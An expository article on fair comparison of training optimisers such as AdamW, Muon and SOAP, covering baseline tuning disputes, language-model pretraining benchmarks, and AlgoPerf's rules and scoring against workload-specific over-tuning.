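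More recent figures for AdamW and Muon come from Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*. They trained two small language models and two small Vision Transformers, and tried 23 settings per optimiser on each. They then calculated how much worse the result would have been, on average, if only some of the 23 had been available:

| Settings available | Average penalty for AdamW | Average penalty for Muon |
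|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

When both optimisers were tuned over all 23 settings, Muon's loss over the course of training was 3% to 4% lower than AdamW's on the language models, for the same amount of data. With one random setting each, Muon's extra penalty of about six points would probably have cancelled that lead. This estimate is rough because the penalties are averages that include the vision tasks, and because they depend on how well the 23 settings covered each optimiser's search space.

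### The goal of the tuning

Two researchers can use the same search space and budget and still tune for different goals. One may want the lowest possible error within a generous time limit, while the other may want to reach a fixed error as fast as possible.

Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ResNet-50 twice, trying the same 100 settings first in runs of 186,666 steps and then in runs of 233,333. The same setting won both times, so the winning runs differed only in the learning-rate schedule, which stretched to fit the longer run. They repeated each winning run with 20 random seeds. The median error was 22.7% for the short run and 22.6% for the long one, and individual repeats ranged from 22.4% to 23.0%.

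The short run therefore reached almost the same error in 20% fewer steps. If a paper had presented the short run as a new optimiser and used the long run from earlier literature as the baseline, readers would have seen a 20% saving, even though both runs used AdamW with identical settings.

Unequal comparisons are easy to make by accident. Most published results come from people competing for the lowest error, who have no reason to look for the shortest run that would achieve it. The usual learning-rate schedules make the problem worse, because the best results tend to come near the end, when the rate is low. A long schedule therefore delays those results even if the model doesn't need the extra steps.

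### Control of the baseline

The inventors of a method usually make these choices for both their method and the baseline. Dahl and colleagues describe how researchers acting in good faith can handicap the baseline. They may pick a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method without checking whether it suits the old one. On tasks where overfitting is the main danger, they may give too little regularisation to a baseline that fits the training data faster. Dahl and colleagues note that careless experiments, which take the least work, also tend to produce the most impressive results.

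Careful researchers run into the same problem when compute is short. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) proposes two variants of Muon and compares them with another variant, AdaMuon. Muon's learning rate and scaling rule did not suit AdaMuon. The researchers therefore ran a separate search for AdaMuon on a 130-million-parameter model and extrapolated from it to a 300-million-parameter model. At 1.2 billion parameters, they lacked the compute for a broad AdaMuon search.

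Some tuning never appears in a paper. A researcher who tries 1,000 update rules on a few tasks and publishes the one that works "without much tuning" has in effect tuned the rule itself. Dahl and colleagues do not object to this as long as the rule also works on new workloads.

### Disputes between 2017 and 2022

Dahl and colleagues recount four cases in which researchers retested a well-known claim with a better-tuned baseline. Two of the retesters, Zachary Nado and Ehsan Amid, also helped to design AlgoPerf, so the account comes partly from the retesters' side.

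Wilson and colleagues (2017) claimed that adaptive methods such as Adam produce models that do worse on new data. They constructed a simple problem on which an adaptive method generalises badly and SGD generalises well. In their experiments on real networks, SGD with momentum also beat Adam and two similar methods by a wide margin. Choi and colleagues (2019) replied that SGD won those experiments only because Wilson and colleagues had left Adam's $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ at their defaults and tuned only a constant learning rate. When Choi and colleagues tuned all of Adam's hyperparameters and let the learning rate decay, Adam matched SGD with momentum or did slightly better.

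Adam's formula shows why $\epsilon$ matters so much. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, Adam divides every parameter's averaged gradient by almost the same number:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\,\hat m_t$$

This is SGD with momentum and a learning rate proportional to $\alpha/\epsilon$. Adam with a large $\epsilon$ therefore closely approximates SGD with momentum, and should never perform much worse than it if the search is thorough and includes such values. This may also be why Choi and colleagues found it more efficient to search over the ratio $\alpha/\epsilon$ than over the two values separately.

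The second dispute concerned large batches, which let many processors share the work of each step. Yang You and colleagues introduced two optimisers, LARS (2017) and LAMB (2020), which adjust the size of the update layer by layer, and argued that large batches required them. MLPerf Training adopted LARS for ResNet-50, and entrants used it to train very quickly. Nado and colleagues (2021) then obtained similar speeds using ordinary Nesterov momentum, with batches of up to 32,768 images. They also showed that a well-tuned Adam could beat LAMB at training BERT, a language model, and concluded that there was no convincing evidence for preferring LARS or LAMB.

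To match the MLPerf results, Nado and colleagues had to copy several details that have nothing to do with LARS, such as exempting the bias parameters from regularisation and starting certain batch-normalisation parameters below one. Anyone who ran Nesterov momentum without these details and compared it with the published results could have mistaken the effect of the details for an advantage of LARS.

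RAdam was designed to correct Adam's unreliable step sizes at the start of training, when Adam has processed few gradients. Its inventors reported in 2020 that it beat Adam with warmup at image classification and translation. Ma and Yarats (2021) tuned the warmup and found that Adam did as well as RAdam or slightly better.

The final case went on the longest. In 2010 Martens used a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to show that methods using information about how parameters interact have a large advantage. The autoencoder became a standard test for such methods, which include Shampoo. Amid and colleagues (2022) found that RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam that treats each parameter separately, also worked reasonably well on it with enough tuning. They argued that improvements to such simple methods could practically eliminate the gap.

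In the first three cases, the claimed advantage vanished against a tuned baseline. The new methods may still have had a different advantage. If RAdam needs no tuned warmup, it saves its users work, though it offers nothing more to someone who does tune the warmup. Retests can also be unfair to the new method, because a researcher trying to defend a baseline may tune it more than the inventors tuned their own method.

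### Claimed and measured speed-ups in language-model training

Many papers have since made similar claims about pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, reporting optimisers 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW to see how much of the reported speedup remained when all the optimisers were tuned equally.

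They trained models in the style of Meta's Llama 2, with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. Most runs used one to eight times this amount, and some of the smaller models used 16 times.

The researchers started each optimiser near its inventors' recommended settings and varied one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed across the first six. Full searches at 1.2 billion parameters would have required too much compute, so they predicted the best settings with formulas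 fitted to the earlier results. In one check with AdamW, a full search lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

To turn losses into speed-ups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\hat L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

The comparison divides the calculated number of tokens AdamW would need to match a rival's loss by the number the rival used. A result of 1.4× means AdamW would need 40% more text. The measure ignores differences in time per step, which are estimated at under 10% for good implementations.

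Much of the claimed progress came from AdamW's poorly tuned learning rate. Several papers used AdamW with a learning rate of about 0.0006, copied from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. Their best learning rate at 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times as high. A paper could therefore report a 2× speed-up over AdamW that came entirely from AdamW's low learning rate.

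| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Measured speed-up | Main problem with the original comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | none of note below 500 million parameters | AdamW's learning rate too low |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average | AdamW's learning rate too low |
| Muon | 1.3× originally, 2× in a later paper | about 1.3× to 1.4× up to 520 million parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion | AdamW's learning rate too low in the later paper |
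| SOAP | 1.4× | 1.2× to 1.3× at 300 and 520 million parameters, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion | few, as its inventors tuned AdamW separately |

Sophia, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature for each parameter, lost its gain in the retest. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW unstable at high learning rates, so the best rate they could find was too low. Three of the four people who ran the retest, David Hall, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma, had also helped to invent Sophia.

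Muon and SOAP, which both work on whole weight matrices, kept a smaller advantage. Matrix-based methods consistently beat the well-tuned AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters. The claim of a 2× advantage for Muon came from the team behind Kimi, a Chinese language model. The team used an AdamW learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009 and, in one experiment, compared the models before the learning rate had finished decaying. Wen and colleagues show that loss curves can cross several times during the decay, so a lead at that stage may not last. They also cite work by the company Essential AI that put Muon's advantage at 1.1× to 1.2×.

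Giving every optimiser the same settings would not have made the comparison fair. Lion, which uses only the direction of the averaged gradient and so updates every weight by the same amount, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6. AdamW worked best with about 0.1, so any shared value would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

### How the ranking changes with model size and training length

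The average speed-ups hide how small some of the differences are. These are the final losses that Wen and colleagues report for four of the optimisers, where lower is better:

| Parameters and training length | AdamW | NAdamW | SOAP | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million, 1× Chinchilla | 3.529 | 3.531 | 3.487 | 3.464 |
| 130 million, 8× | 3.262 | 3.251 | 3.240 | 3.240 |
| 130 million, 16× | 3.207 | 3.200 | 3.191 | 3.192 |
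| 520 million, 1× | 3.110 | 3.100 | 3.079 | 3.073 |
| 520 million, 8× | 2.913 | 2.907 | 2.899 | 2.900 |
| 1.2 billion, 1× | 2.904 | 2.902 | 2.940 | 2.886 |
| 1.2 billion, 8× | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.749 | 2.748 |

Muon is clearly the best of the four in short training runs. Wen and colleagues conclude that SOAP overtakes it in longer runs, but SOAP's lead there is only 0.001, less than the 0.003 they required before accepting a new hyperparameter value. A safer conclusion is that Muon's early lead over SOAP disappears.

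The paper also reports that NAdamW beats Muon on the smallest model at 16× Chinchilla. Its appendix lists two Muon runs for this case. With a learning rate of 0.008, Muon's loss was 3.202, slightly worse than NAdamW's 3.200. Halving the learning rate to 0.004 lowered Muon's loss to 3.192, which is better than NAdamW's.

For models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, Muon's loss is 0.004 lower than AdamW's. The last doubling of AdamW's training data lowered its loss by 0.035, so Muon's lead is equivalent to roughly 10% more data, in line with the reported 1.1× speedup. But a tuning error of 0.003 in loss would remove most of that lead. The Muon model also did no better on ten standard language tasks, averaging 66.98% against 67.15% for the AdamW model.

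Tuning was not quite equal at this size either. For the shortest runs, the appendix lists 20 settings for AdamW, two for Muon and one for SOAP. That may explain why SOAP did so badly in those runs, although it beat AdamW in the longer runs at the same size.

Wen and colleagues extended the trend with a formula and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1× Chinchilla. Their fitted values give a difference of about 0.002 in loss. The formulas miss the measured losses by an average of 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, so this prediction is weak evidence of which would win.

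### A second benchmark with a different winner

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi published *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which ranked the optimisers differently. They trained 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix, which Pagliardini co-invented, performed best overall. MARS came second at the largest size, ahead of Muon.

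Each optimiser was tuned on runs close to the Chinchilla length, and the settings were mostly reused for longer runs, with some retuning. The ranking depended on both training length and batch size. On a model with 124 million parameters and small batches of 16,000 tokens, a version of Muon won the shortest runs. In longer runs AdEMAMix took the lead and AdamW rose to second. MARS and Lion did poorly with these small batches but improved greatly when the batches were eight times as large. At 720 million parameters MARS continued to do well, while Lion fell behind again.

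Results can also depend on which version of an optimiser is tested. Muon's original version applied no weight decay to the weight matrices, and the Kimi team's version does. Semenov and colleagues' benchmark compared the two at three model sizes, and the Kimi team's version did far better at each. An optimiser reported to beat Muon may therefore have beaten only the weaker version.

Semenov and colleagues repeated part of the original SOAP comparison on a model with 583 million parameters. SOAP's inventors had used common software defaults, under which the learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak and weight decay was very low. AdamW beat SOAP when Semenov and colleagues let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak, raised weight decay to 0.1 and removed an extra term from the loss. On their model with 720 million parameters, however, SOAP still beat AdamW in runs up to the Chinchilla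 length, and AdamW overtook it only in longer training. In tests by Wen and colleagues, SOAP was still ahead at eight times the Chinchilla length.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. They used at least 400,000 tokens per batch, while the most thoroughly tuned experiments in the other study used far fewer. They reason that AdEMAMix and MARS average out noise in the gradients, which is most useful when batches are small. This explanation does not fit the results for MARS, which did badly with the smallest batches and better with larger ones.

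Their other explanation, the learning rate, has more support. On models of similar size, they found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002. When Semenov and colleagues checked five learning rates in a longer run, SOAP and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value tested. The best learning rate may therefore be higher, and both optimisers may be better than this benchmark suggests.

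The two studies agree on some points. In both, MARS beat AdamW when batches were large, and Sophia did poorly. In the second, Sophia also diverged in long runs with small batches. AdEMAMix's first place is harder to judge because Wen and colleagues did not test it.

### Muon's remaining advantage

Muon is now used to train very large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among them, and still gives Muon's advantage as roughly 2×. Adoption by several laboratories is some evidence that Muon works at scale, but it does not show how much faster Muon is, because a laboratory that trains one huge model with Muon does not usually train a second with an equally well-tuned AdamW.

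Newer experiments support a smaller figure. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found that Muon with weight decay saved about 10% compared with AdamW on models with 1.2 billion parameters. It also introduced MuonH, which controls the size of the weight matrices directly instead of using weight decay. MuonH's advantage over AdamW was 20% to 30% and grew with training length.

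The evidence for MuonH at larger sizes is weaker. On an 8-billion-parameter model, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand. Wen and colleagues had warned that choosing settings by hand is likely to produce arbitrary rankings. In their tests on the smallest model, halving AdamW's learning rate raised its loss by 0.021, so imperfect tuning could account for a good part of the 0.04 gap.

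Kasimbeg and colleagues also cite evidence for Muon from outside language modelling. In a 2025 comparison by Schaipp, Muon and SOAP reached much lower losses than AdamW on diffusion models of physical systems. Gorishniy and colleagues (2026) found that Muon was the most consistent top performer across 17 tabular datasets.

Whether Muon beats AdamW can also depend on whether they are compared with equal data or equal training time. In experiments by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data. With equal training time, it kept its lead on the vision tasks, but AdamW was 3% to 7% better on the language models. Muon's updates took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW's. These models had fewer than 34 million parameters and used a basic implementation of Muon. Akhtar and colleagues do not expect the result to apply to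 large models, for which other researchers have measured a much smaller slowdown.

Most of these studies compare losses at the end of pretraining, but developers usually train a model further on a narrower set of examples before releasing it. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two optimisers after this extra stage, known as fine-tuning. Models pretrained with Muon were better when pretraining had used little data, but those pretrained with AdamW were better once it had used enough. AdamW needed fewer tokens per parameter to overtake Muon in larger models.

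## The information-and-action test

A neutral contest stops inventors from choosing weak baselines, but entrants still know the workloads in advance and can fit an algorithm to them. Dahl and colleagues saw nothing to discourage this in the open division of MLPerf Training, which lets entrants change the algorithm. Each workload there counts as a separate entry, so a team can use a different algorithm for each one and tune it without limit. AlgoPerf's organisers therefore needed a way to distinguish entries that adapt to any workload from entries that contain stored answers for the benchmark's workloads.

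### The two questions

Dahl and colleagues think it impossible to write rules that settle every case. They offer two questions as a guide:

1. What information does the entry use?
2. What action does its code take on the basis of that information?

They add a rule of thumb that the organisers should accept an entry if it "will run and do something reasonable on unseen workloads" without further engineering by a person. A program that contains settings for eight known networks and crashes on a ninth fails this test. But the programmer can fix the crash by adding one line that applies a standard setting to any unfamiliar network. The program then passes, but it still breaks the rules, which prohibit any hard-coded behaviour based on identifying a specific workload. The organisers can therefore use the rule of thumb to reject crude cases, but they need the two questions to judge the rest.

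A test cannot rely only on what information an optimiser uses, because legitimate algorithms need details that also identify the workload. Shampoo, for example, needs each layer's shape to build its rescaling matrices. A network's full list of shapes identifies it within the benchmark, but a ban on reading shapes would rule out Shampoo. AlgoPerf already restricts information to basic facts about the layers and the dataset. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes some interesting methods, such as K-FAC, which needs a detailed description of the network's architecture.

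The action alone does not establish a violation either. Setting the learning rate to 0.0033 is harmless if the program does it for every workload, but it is a violation if the program does it only when it identifies the task as click prediction on Criteo, where 0.0033 was NAdamW's best learning rate in the search that set AlgoPerf's targets.

The table combines the two questions. The example in the top right is constructed, and the others follow from the guidelines.

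| | Action that makes sense on any workload | Action prepared for one workload |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Allowed: use SGD for one type of layer and Adam for another | Prohibited: if the dataset is very large, load the settings tuned for Criteo |
| Information that identifies the workload | Allowed: read every layer's shape to decide how much memory to reserve | Prohibited: match the list of shapes to a known network and load its settings |

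The verdict in all four cells depends on the action, but identifying the kind of action requires the information. For example, a stored learning rate is a default or a lookup depending on the condition that triggers it.

### Allowed cases

The pseudocode in this section is simplified, and its thresholds are invented. This entry treats layers differently according to their type:

```
for layer in model:
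    if layer.type == "batch normalisation":
        update(layer, SGD)
    else:
        update(layer, Adam)
```

The rules allow it because the same code would do the same thing on any network with batch-normalisation layers. Under the guidelines, an entry may run different code when a model has convolutional layers, but it should not need to identify the workload as ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The Muon entries on the 2026 leaderboard depend on this permission because, according to Kasimbeg and colleagues, they use Muon for most weight matrices and AdamW for embeddings and one-dimensional parameters.

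The next entry saves memory on large layers:

```
for layer in model:
    if max(layer.rows, layer.columns) > 10000:
        update(layer, low_memory_version)
    else:
        update(layer, full_version)
```

This is also allowed. An embedding table with 50,000 rows would give Shampoo a rescaling matrix of 2.5 billion entries, which takes 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The processors in the first competition had 16 gigabytes of memory. Any network with such a layer has the same problem, whether or not the benchmark includes it.

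The third entry uses no information about the workload:

```
learning_rate = 0.002    # best of 10,000 offline runs
train(model, learning_rate)
```

The organisers accept this number even if the search behind it used a huge amount of computing. Dahl and colleagues think a single setting has some hope of working on new workloads because it has to work on all the benchmark's workloads at once. Under external tuning, an entrant may even submit a short list of stored settings, provided that the organisers draw on the same list for every workload.

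A similar principle decides what counts as part of the training algorithm. Dropout is a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Entrants may change its strength in networks that already have dropout layers, but they may not add new ones, because that would require knowledge of the network's architecture. They may add a penalty on large weights to any network's loss, because this doesn't require that knowledge.

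### Prohibited cases

A workload fingerprint is incidental information that reveals which benchmark task is running. This is the clearest violation that Dahl and colleagues describe:

```
fingerprint = hash(shapes of all parameters)
settings = tuned_settings[fingerprint]
```

The hash turns the list of shapes into a short code, and the table holds the best settings for each known code. The shapes are legitimate information, but here their only use is to tell the benchmark's networks apart. The table doesn't help a user with a new network.

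Stored results of offline tuning are prohibited even without an explicit fingerprint. This constructed case is the one in the top right of the earlier table:

```
if number_of_training_examples > 4000000000:
    learning_rate = 0.0033
```

The rule's learning rate comes from tuning on Criteo, which has 4.2 billion examples and was the only one of AlgoPerf's original datasets above the threshold. The rule still reads like a general one about large datasets. If an entrant had found it by training on many other large datasets, there would be a good case for allowing it. The code would be identical, so a judge would have to ask where the learning rate came from.

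The last case stores the result of training itself:

```
if fingerprint == resnet50_on_imagenet:
    parameters = load("trained_resnet50")
```

This entry would reach its target almost immediately because somebody had trained the network before timing began. It would top the ResNet-50 ranking without containing any training algorithm.

### What a lookup table would save

Under the self-tuning ruleset, a program can honestly use several stored settings by trying them one after another during the timed run. NAdamW Sequential, an entry in the first competition, did this with three settings. Kasimbeg and colleagues report its times, which can be used to estimate how much time a lookup would have saved.

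The time limit for self-tuning was then three times the normal limit, so each setting could run for about one normal limit. On the Vision Transformer, the entry finished in 1.58 times the normal limit. If the first setting ran for its full share before failing, the second took only 0.58 times the normal limit. The last column below gives figures for four workloads under this assumption.

| Workload | NAdamW baseline | NAdamW Sequential | Successful setting alone (estimate) |
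|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Translation | 0.84 | 2.36 | 0.36 |
| Click prediction | 0.75 | 2.96 | 0.96 |

With a fingerprint to pick the right setting, the entry would have been faster than the baseline instead of slower on three of these workloads. On translation it would have taken less than half the baseline's time. The table would have no setting for a tenth workload, so someone with that workload would get no speedup and would have to search as NAdamW Sequential did.

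### Learned optimisers

In a learned optimiser, a small neural network typically computes the updates, and its weights are learned from a collection of other training tasks. The rules allow learned optimisers and hyperparameters found by a similar process, but Dahl and colleagues ask entrants to disclose information about the tasks they used.

The disclosure matters because nobody can read a learned optimiser's weights the way they can read an if-statement. An optimiser trained on ResNet-50 and the other benchmark workloads could develop behaviour that suits those networks and no others. Its benchmark score would then be a result on its own training data. The guidelines require entrants to disclose the training workloads but do not say that they must exclude the benchmark's own, so judges and readers have to decide how much a result is worth once they know what the optimiser was trained on.

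Abhinav Moudgil, of the Mila institute and Concordia University, entered two versions of a learned optimiser called Sinv6 in the first competition. According to its description, it was trained on small tasks. Each version reached the target on four of the eight workloads within the time limit, though much more slowly than the baseline. On DeepSpeech, the better version took 2.21 times the normal time limit, and the baseline took 0.65. These are poor results for a contest, but the successes are evidence of some generality, because the optimiser had to handle networks far larger than those it was trained on. A faster optimiser trained on the eight workloads themselves would not have provided that evidence.

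### The batch-size exception

Entrants may choose a batch size for each workload in advance, because algorithms need different amounts of memory. SGD with momentum stores one extra number per parameter and Adam stores two, while Shampoo also stores its rescaling matrices. A single batch size would either waste memory for algorithms that need less or crash those that need more. In version 1 of the benchmark, batch size is still "the only workload-dependent parameter permitted by the API", according to Kasimbeg and colleagues.

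The exception leaves room for some per-workload tuning. Batch size affects how well a model trains, so an entrant can look for the batch size that reaches the target soonest on each workload, even if a larger one would fit in memory. It can also carry other settings with it. Many practitioners raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size $B$, for instance by the rule

$$\eta = 0.001\,\sqrt{B/256}$$

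Batches of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 examples then give learning rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. The rule is general, but an entrant who knows the best learning rate for each workload can choose the batch size that produces it. The hardware limits this trick to some extent, because a batch far below its capacity leaves the processors partly idle and slows training, and one far above it will not fit. The benchmark's rules prohibit using the batch size to identify the workload, as a program would if it treated 1,024 and 1,025 as codes for two different workloads.

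### The spirit jury

The rules and software cannot rule out every trick, so Dahl and colleagues leave specific cases to a "spirit jury", a panel that can disqualify an entry for violating the purpose of the benchmark, even if it scores well and breaks no explicit rule. SPEC, an organisation that benchmarks computer systems, has a similar rule for compilers.

The purpose of a contest determines what its judges should object to. Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* sets out the policy of a language-model contest with a single task. The organisers let entrants tune Adam's hyperparameters offline, since a good result on the task is the whole aim, but object to entrants who run thousands of random seeds and pick the luckiest. They admit that there is no perfectly clean line, and reserve the right to disqualify entries that go against the spirit of the contest.

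AlgoPerf's test has not changed in substance since 2023. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, which covers the first competition, requires entries to train all workloads without additional workload-specific settings. The 2026 report lets self-tuning entries adjust their hyperparameters during training by any procedure that can generalise to new workloads. Version 1 gives entrants more control over batch-normalisation statistics and the parameters used for evaluation, but neither change gives them a new way to set hyperparameters for a known workload.

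No ruling by the spirit jury appears to be public. In their analysis of the first competition, Kasimbeg and colleagues explain that some scores did not count because runs missed their targets, crashed or took more than four times as long as the fastest valid run, or because an entry trained only one of a base workload and its modified version. They mention no disqualification for over-specialisation. MLCommons describes exclusions only from prize money, which the working group's chairs and their organisations could not win. It also withheld the self-tuning prize because several competing entries had ties to the chairs and the baselines were hard to beat.

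The lack of a ruling is weak evidence that nobody over-specialised. MLCommons publishes the code of all entries, so anyone using a fingerprint would have had to do so in public, which is probably a strong deterrent. Publishing the code does much less to reveal specialisation that leaves no obvious trace in it.

### A formula that works as a lookup table

In a hypothetical borderline case, an entrant tunes the learning rate separately on eight benchmark workloads, then submits a smooth formula that calculates the learning rate from the number of parameters in the network. The formula applies to every network and contains no workload names or if-statements. Its shape determines whether it is a general rule or a lookup table.

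One candidate is a power law, $\eta = aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. It has two adjustable constants. Another starts from a default learning rate $\eta_0$ and adds a narrow bump at the size $N_i$ of each benchmark network:

$$\log_2 \eta(N) = \log_2 \eta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8} c_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log_2 N - \log_2 N_i)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The constant $c_i$ corrects the default learning rate to the best one for workload $i$, and $s$ sets the width of the bumps. With $s = 0.1$, a bump fades almost completely within a third of a doubling in size. The default here is 0.002, and all the sizes and best learning rates are invented.

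| Parameters (millions) | Best learning rate | Power law | Bump formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0034 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0029 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.0022 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.0019 | 0.004 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.001 |
| 19.2 (not in the benchmark) | unknown | 0.0018 | 0.0020 |

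The power law captures a mild trend towards lower learning rates in larger networks, but is off by a factor of two on several workloads. The bump formula reproduces all eight tuned values. It returns roughly the default on any other network, so it also gives a reasonable value on unseen workloads.

Taken literally, the two questions do not distinguish between these formulas. Both formulas use the parameter count, which is general information, and both apply the same calculation to every network. A judge who looks at the effect would see that the bump formula uses the parameter count to identify each network and return a stored result of offline tuning, which the rules prohibit. The power law is closer to a single default found by a compute-intensive search. Its two constants cannot store eight unrelated learning rates, so it can only fit the benchmark well if size helps to predict the learning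 rate.

Two checks would help a judge: comparing the number of fitted constants with the number of workloads, and changing a network slightly to see how much the learning rate changes. When the 16-million-parameter network grows by 20%, the power law lowers the learning rate by 4%, while the bump formula halves it from 0.004 to 0.002, a jump that no plausible theory of training predicts.

Neither check gives a sharp boundary. A formula with four constants could partly describe a trend and partly encode the benchmark's answers. The entrant could also replace the bump formula with a small neural network trained to give the same outputs, whose weights would contain no recognisable sizes. The network might then qualify as a learned set of hyperparameters, which the rules allow with disclosure. A close fit is even more suspicious on real workloads than in this example, because their best learning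 rate depends on much more than size.

Settings that differ by layer type are permitted, but they can have a similar effect. Among AlgoPerf's base workloads, only DeepSpeech uses LSTM layers, which are designed for sequences. A special learning rate for LSTM layers is therefore legitimate, but within the benchmark it affects only DeepSpeech. Each such choice may be easy to defend, but an entry with eight of them could have a separate setting for nearly every workload.

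### Implicit tuning

Implicit tuning, unlike the cases so far, leaves nothing in the code that a careful reader might question. An inventor tries 1,000 methods on the benchmark and submits the one that suits it best. The submitted code contains only that method, with one default setting, while the other 999 attempts remain on the inventor's computer or have been deleted.

The inventor does not need to be dishonest, or even to have made all the attempts. Dahl and colleagues point out that publication bias can have the same effect. If 1,000 teams each try one method and only those with good results publish, the published methods have still been selected on the benchmark. Dahl and colleagues also consider it nearly impossible to measure how much tuning went into developing an algorithm.

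A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Assume that 1,000 methods are equally good in general, but that each is somewhat faster or slower on any particular workload because of how well it happens to suit it. Let these differences be independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% of the training time. Averaging over $W$ workloads shrinks the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{W}$, and the best of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The expected apparent advantage of the winner is therefore

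$$3.24 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{W}}$$

With eight workloads, this comes to 11.5%. The winner would look like a solid advance, but its expected advantage on new workloads would be zero.

In practice, methods also differ in general quality. Suppose the standard deviation of that quality, $\tau$, is 5%. The winner's apparent advantage then combines quality and luck, and the expected share due to quality is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/W)$. The table gives the results for 1,000 methods.

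| Workloads in the benchmark | Apparent advantage if all methods are equally good | Apparent advantage if quality varies | Real advantage if quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 7% |
| 8 | 11% | 20% | 13% |
| 100 | 3% | 17% | 16% |

In the model, one-fifth of the apparent gain carries over to new tasks with one workload, and about two-thirds with eight. The estimate for eight is optimistic because it treats the workloads as independent. AlgoPerf's two speech workloads use the same recordings and its two image classifiers use the same pictures, so a method that happens to suit one workload in a pair may well suit the other. The eight workloads are therefore equivalent to somewhat fewer independent ones.

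The model also supports Dahl and colleagues' view that such tuning is harmless if the algorithm works on new workloads. When methods vary in quality, a search through 1,000 of them finds one that really is better, by 13% in the eight-workload case. A rule against trying many methods would prevent such discoveries, and nobody could enforce it. Users need to know how much of the advantage remains on their own tasks, however the inventor arrived at the method.

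On this view, generalisation excuses the hidden search, so someone has to measure it on workloads that played no part in that search. More results from the inventor's own tasks cannot show generalisation, because the search already used those tasks. Dahl and colleagues propose a standard set of workloads, so that inventors cannot pick the ones that suit them; strict limits on tuning for each workload; larger and more varied sets of workloads with a single overall score; and perhaps new, randomly generated variants.

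The choice of new workloads matters as much as their number. A version of ResNet-50 with a different activation function is new only in a narrow sense. NAdamW's settings usually still work after such edits but often fail on a different kind of task. A method can therefore pass on many edited networks and still be fitted to the original tasks. The organisers also need to choose the new workloads after entrants have frozen their code, because entrants who see their results and then revise their algorithms are implicitly tuning to those workloads.

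## Scoring rules and held-out workloads

Judges cannot tell from the code whether an entrant picked one method out of 1,000 because it happened to suit the benchmark. AlgoPerf therefore also needs rules that make specialisation a poor strategy even when nobody detects it. Its scoring formula gives little credit for speed on a single workload, and both tuning rulesets limit how far an entry can adapt to each workload. For the first competition, the organisers also randomly drew held-out workloads, which were modified versions of the base workloads.

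### From training times to a score

If entry $s$ takes time $t_{s,w}$ to reach the target on workload $w$, its performance ratio is that time divided by the fastest time of any entry:

$$r_{s,w} = \frac{t_{s,w}}{\min_{s'} t_{s',w}}$$

The fastest entry has a ratio of 1, and an entry that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2. An entry that misses the target has an infinite ratio.

Dahl and colleagues combine these ratios in a performance profile, a type of curve that Dolan and Moré introduced in 2002. For each value of $\tau$, it gives the share of the $n$ workloads on which the entry's ratio is at most $\tau$:

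$$\rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{w : r_{s,w} \le \tau\}\bigr|$$

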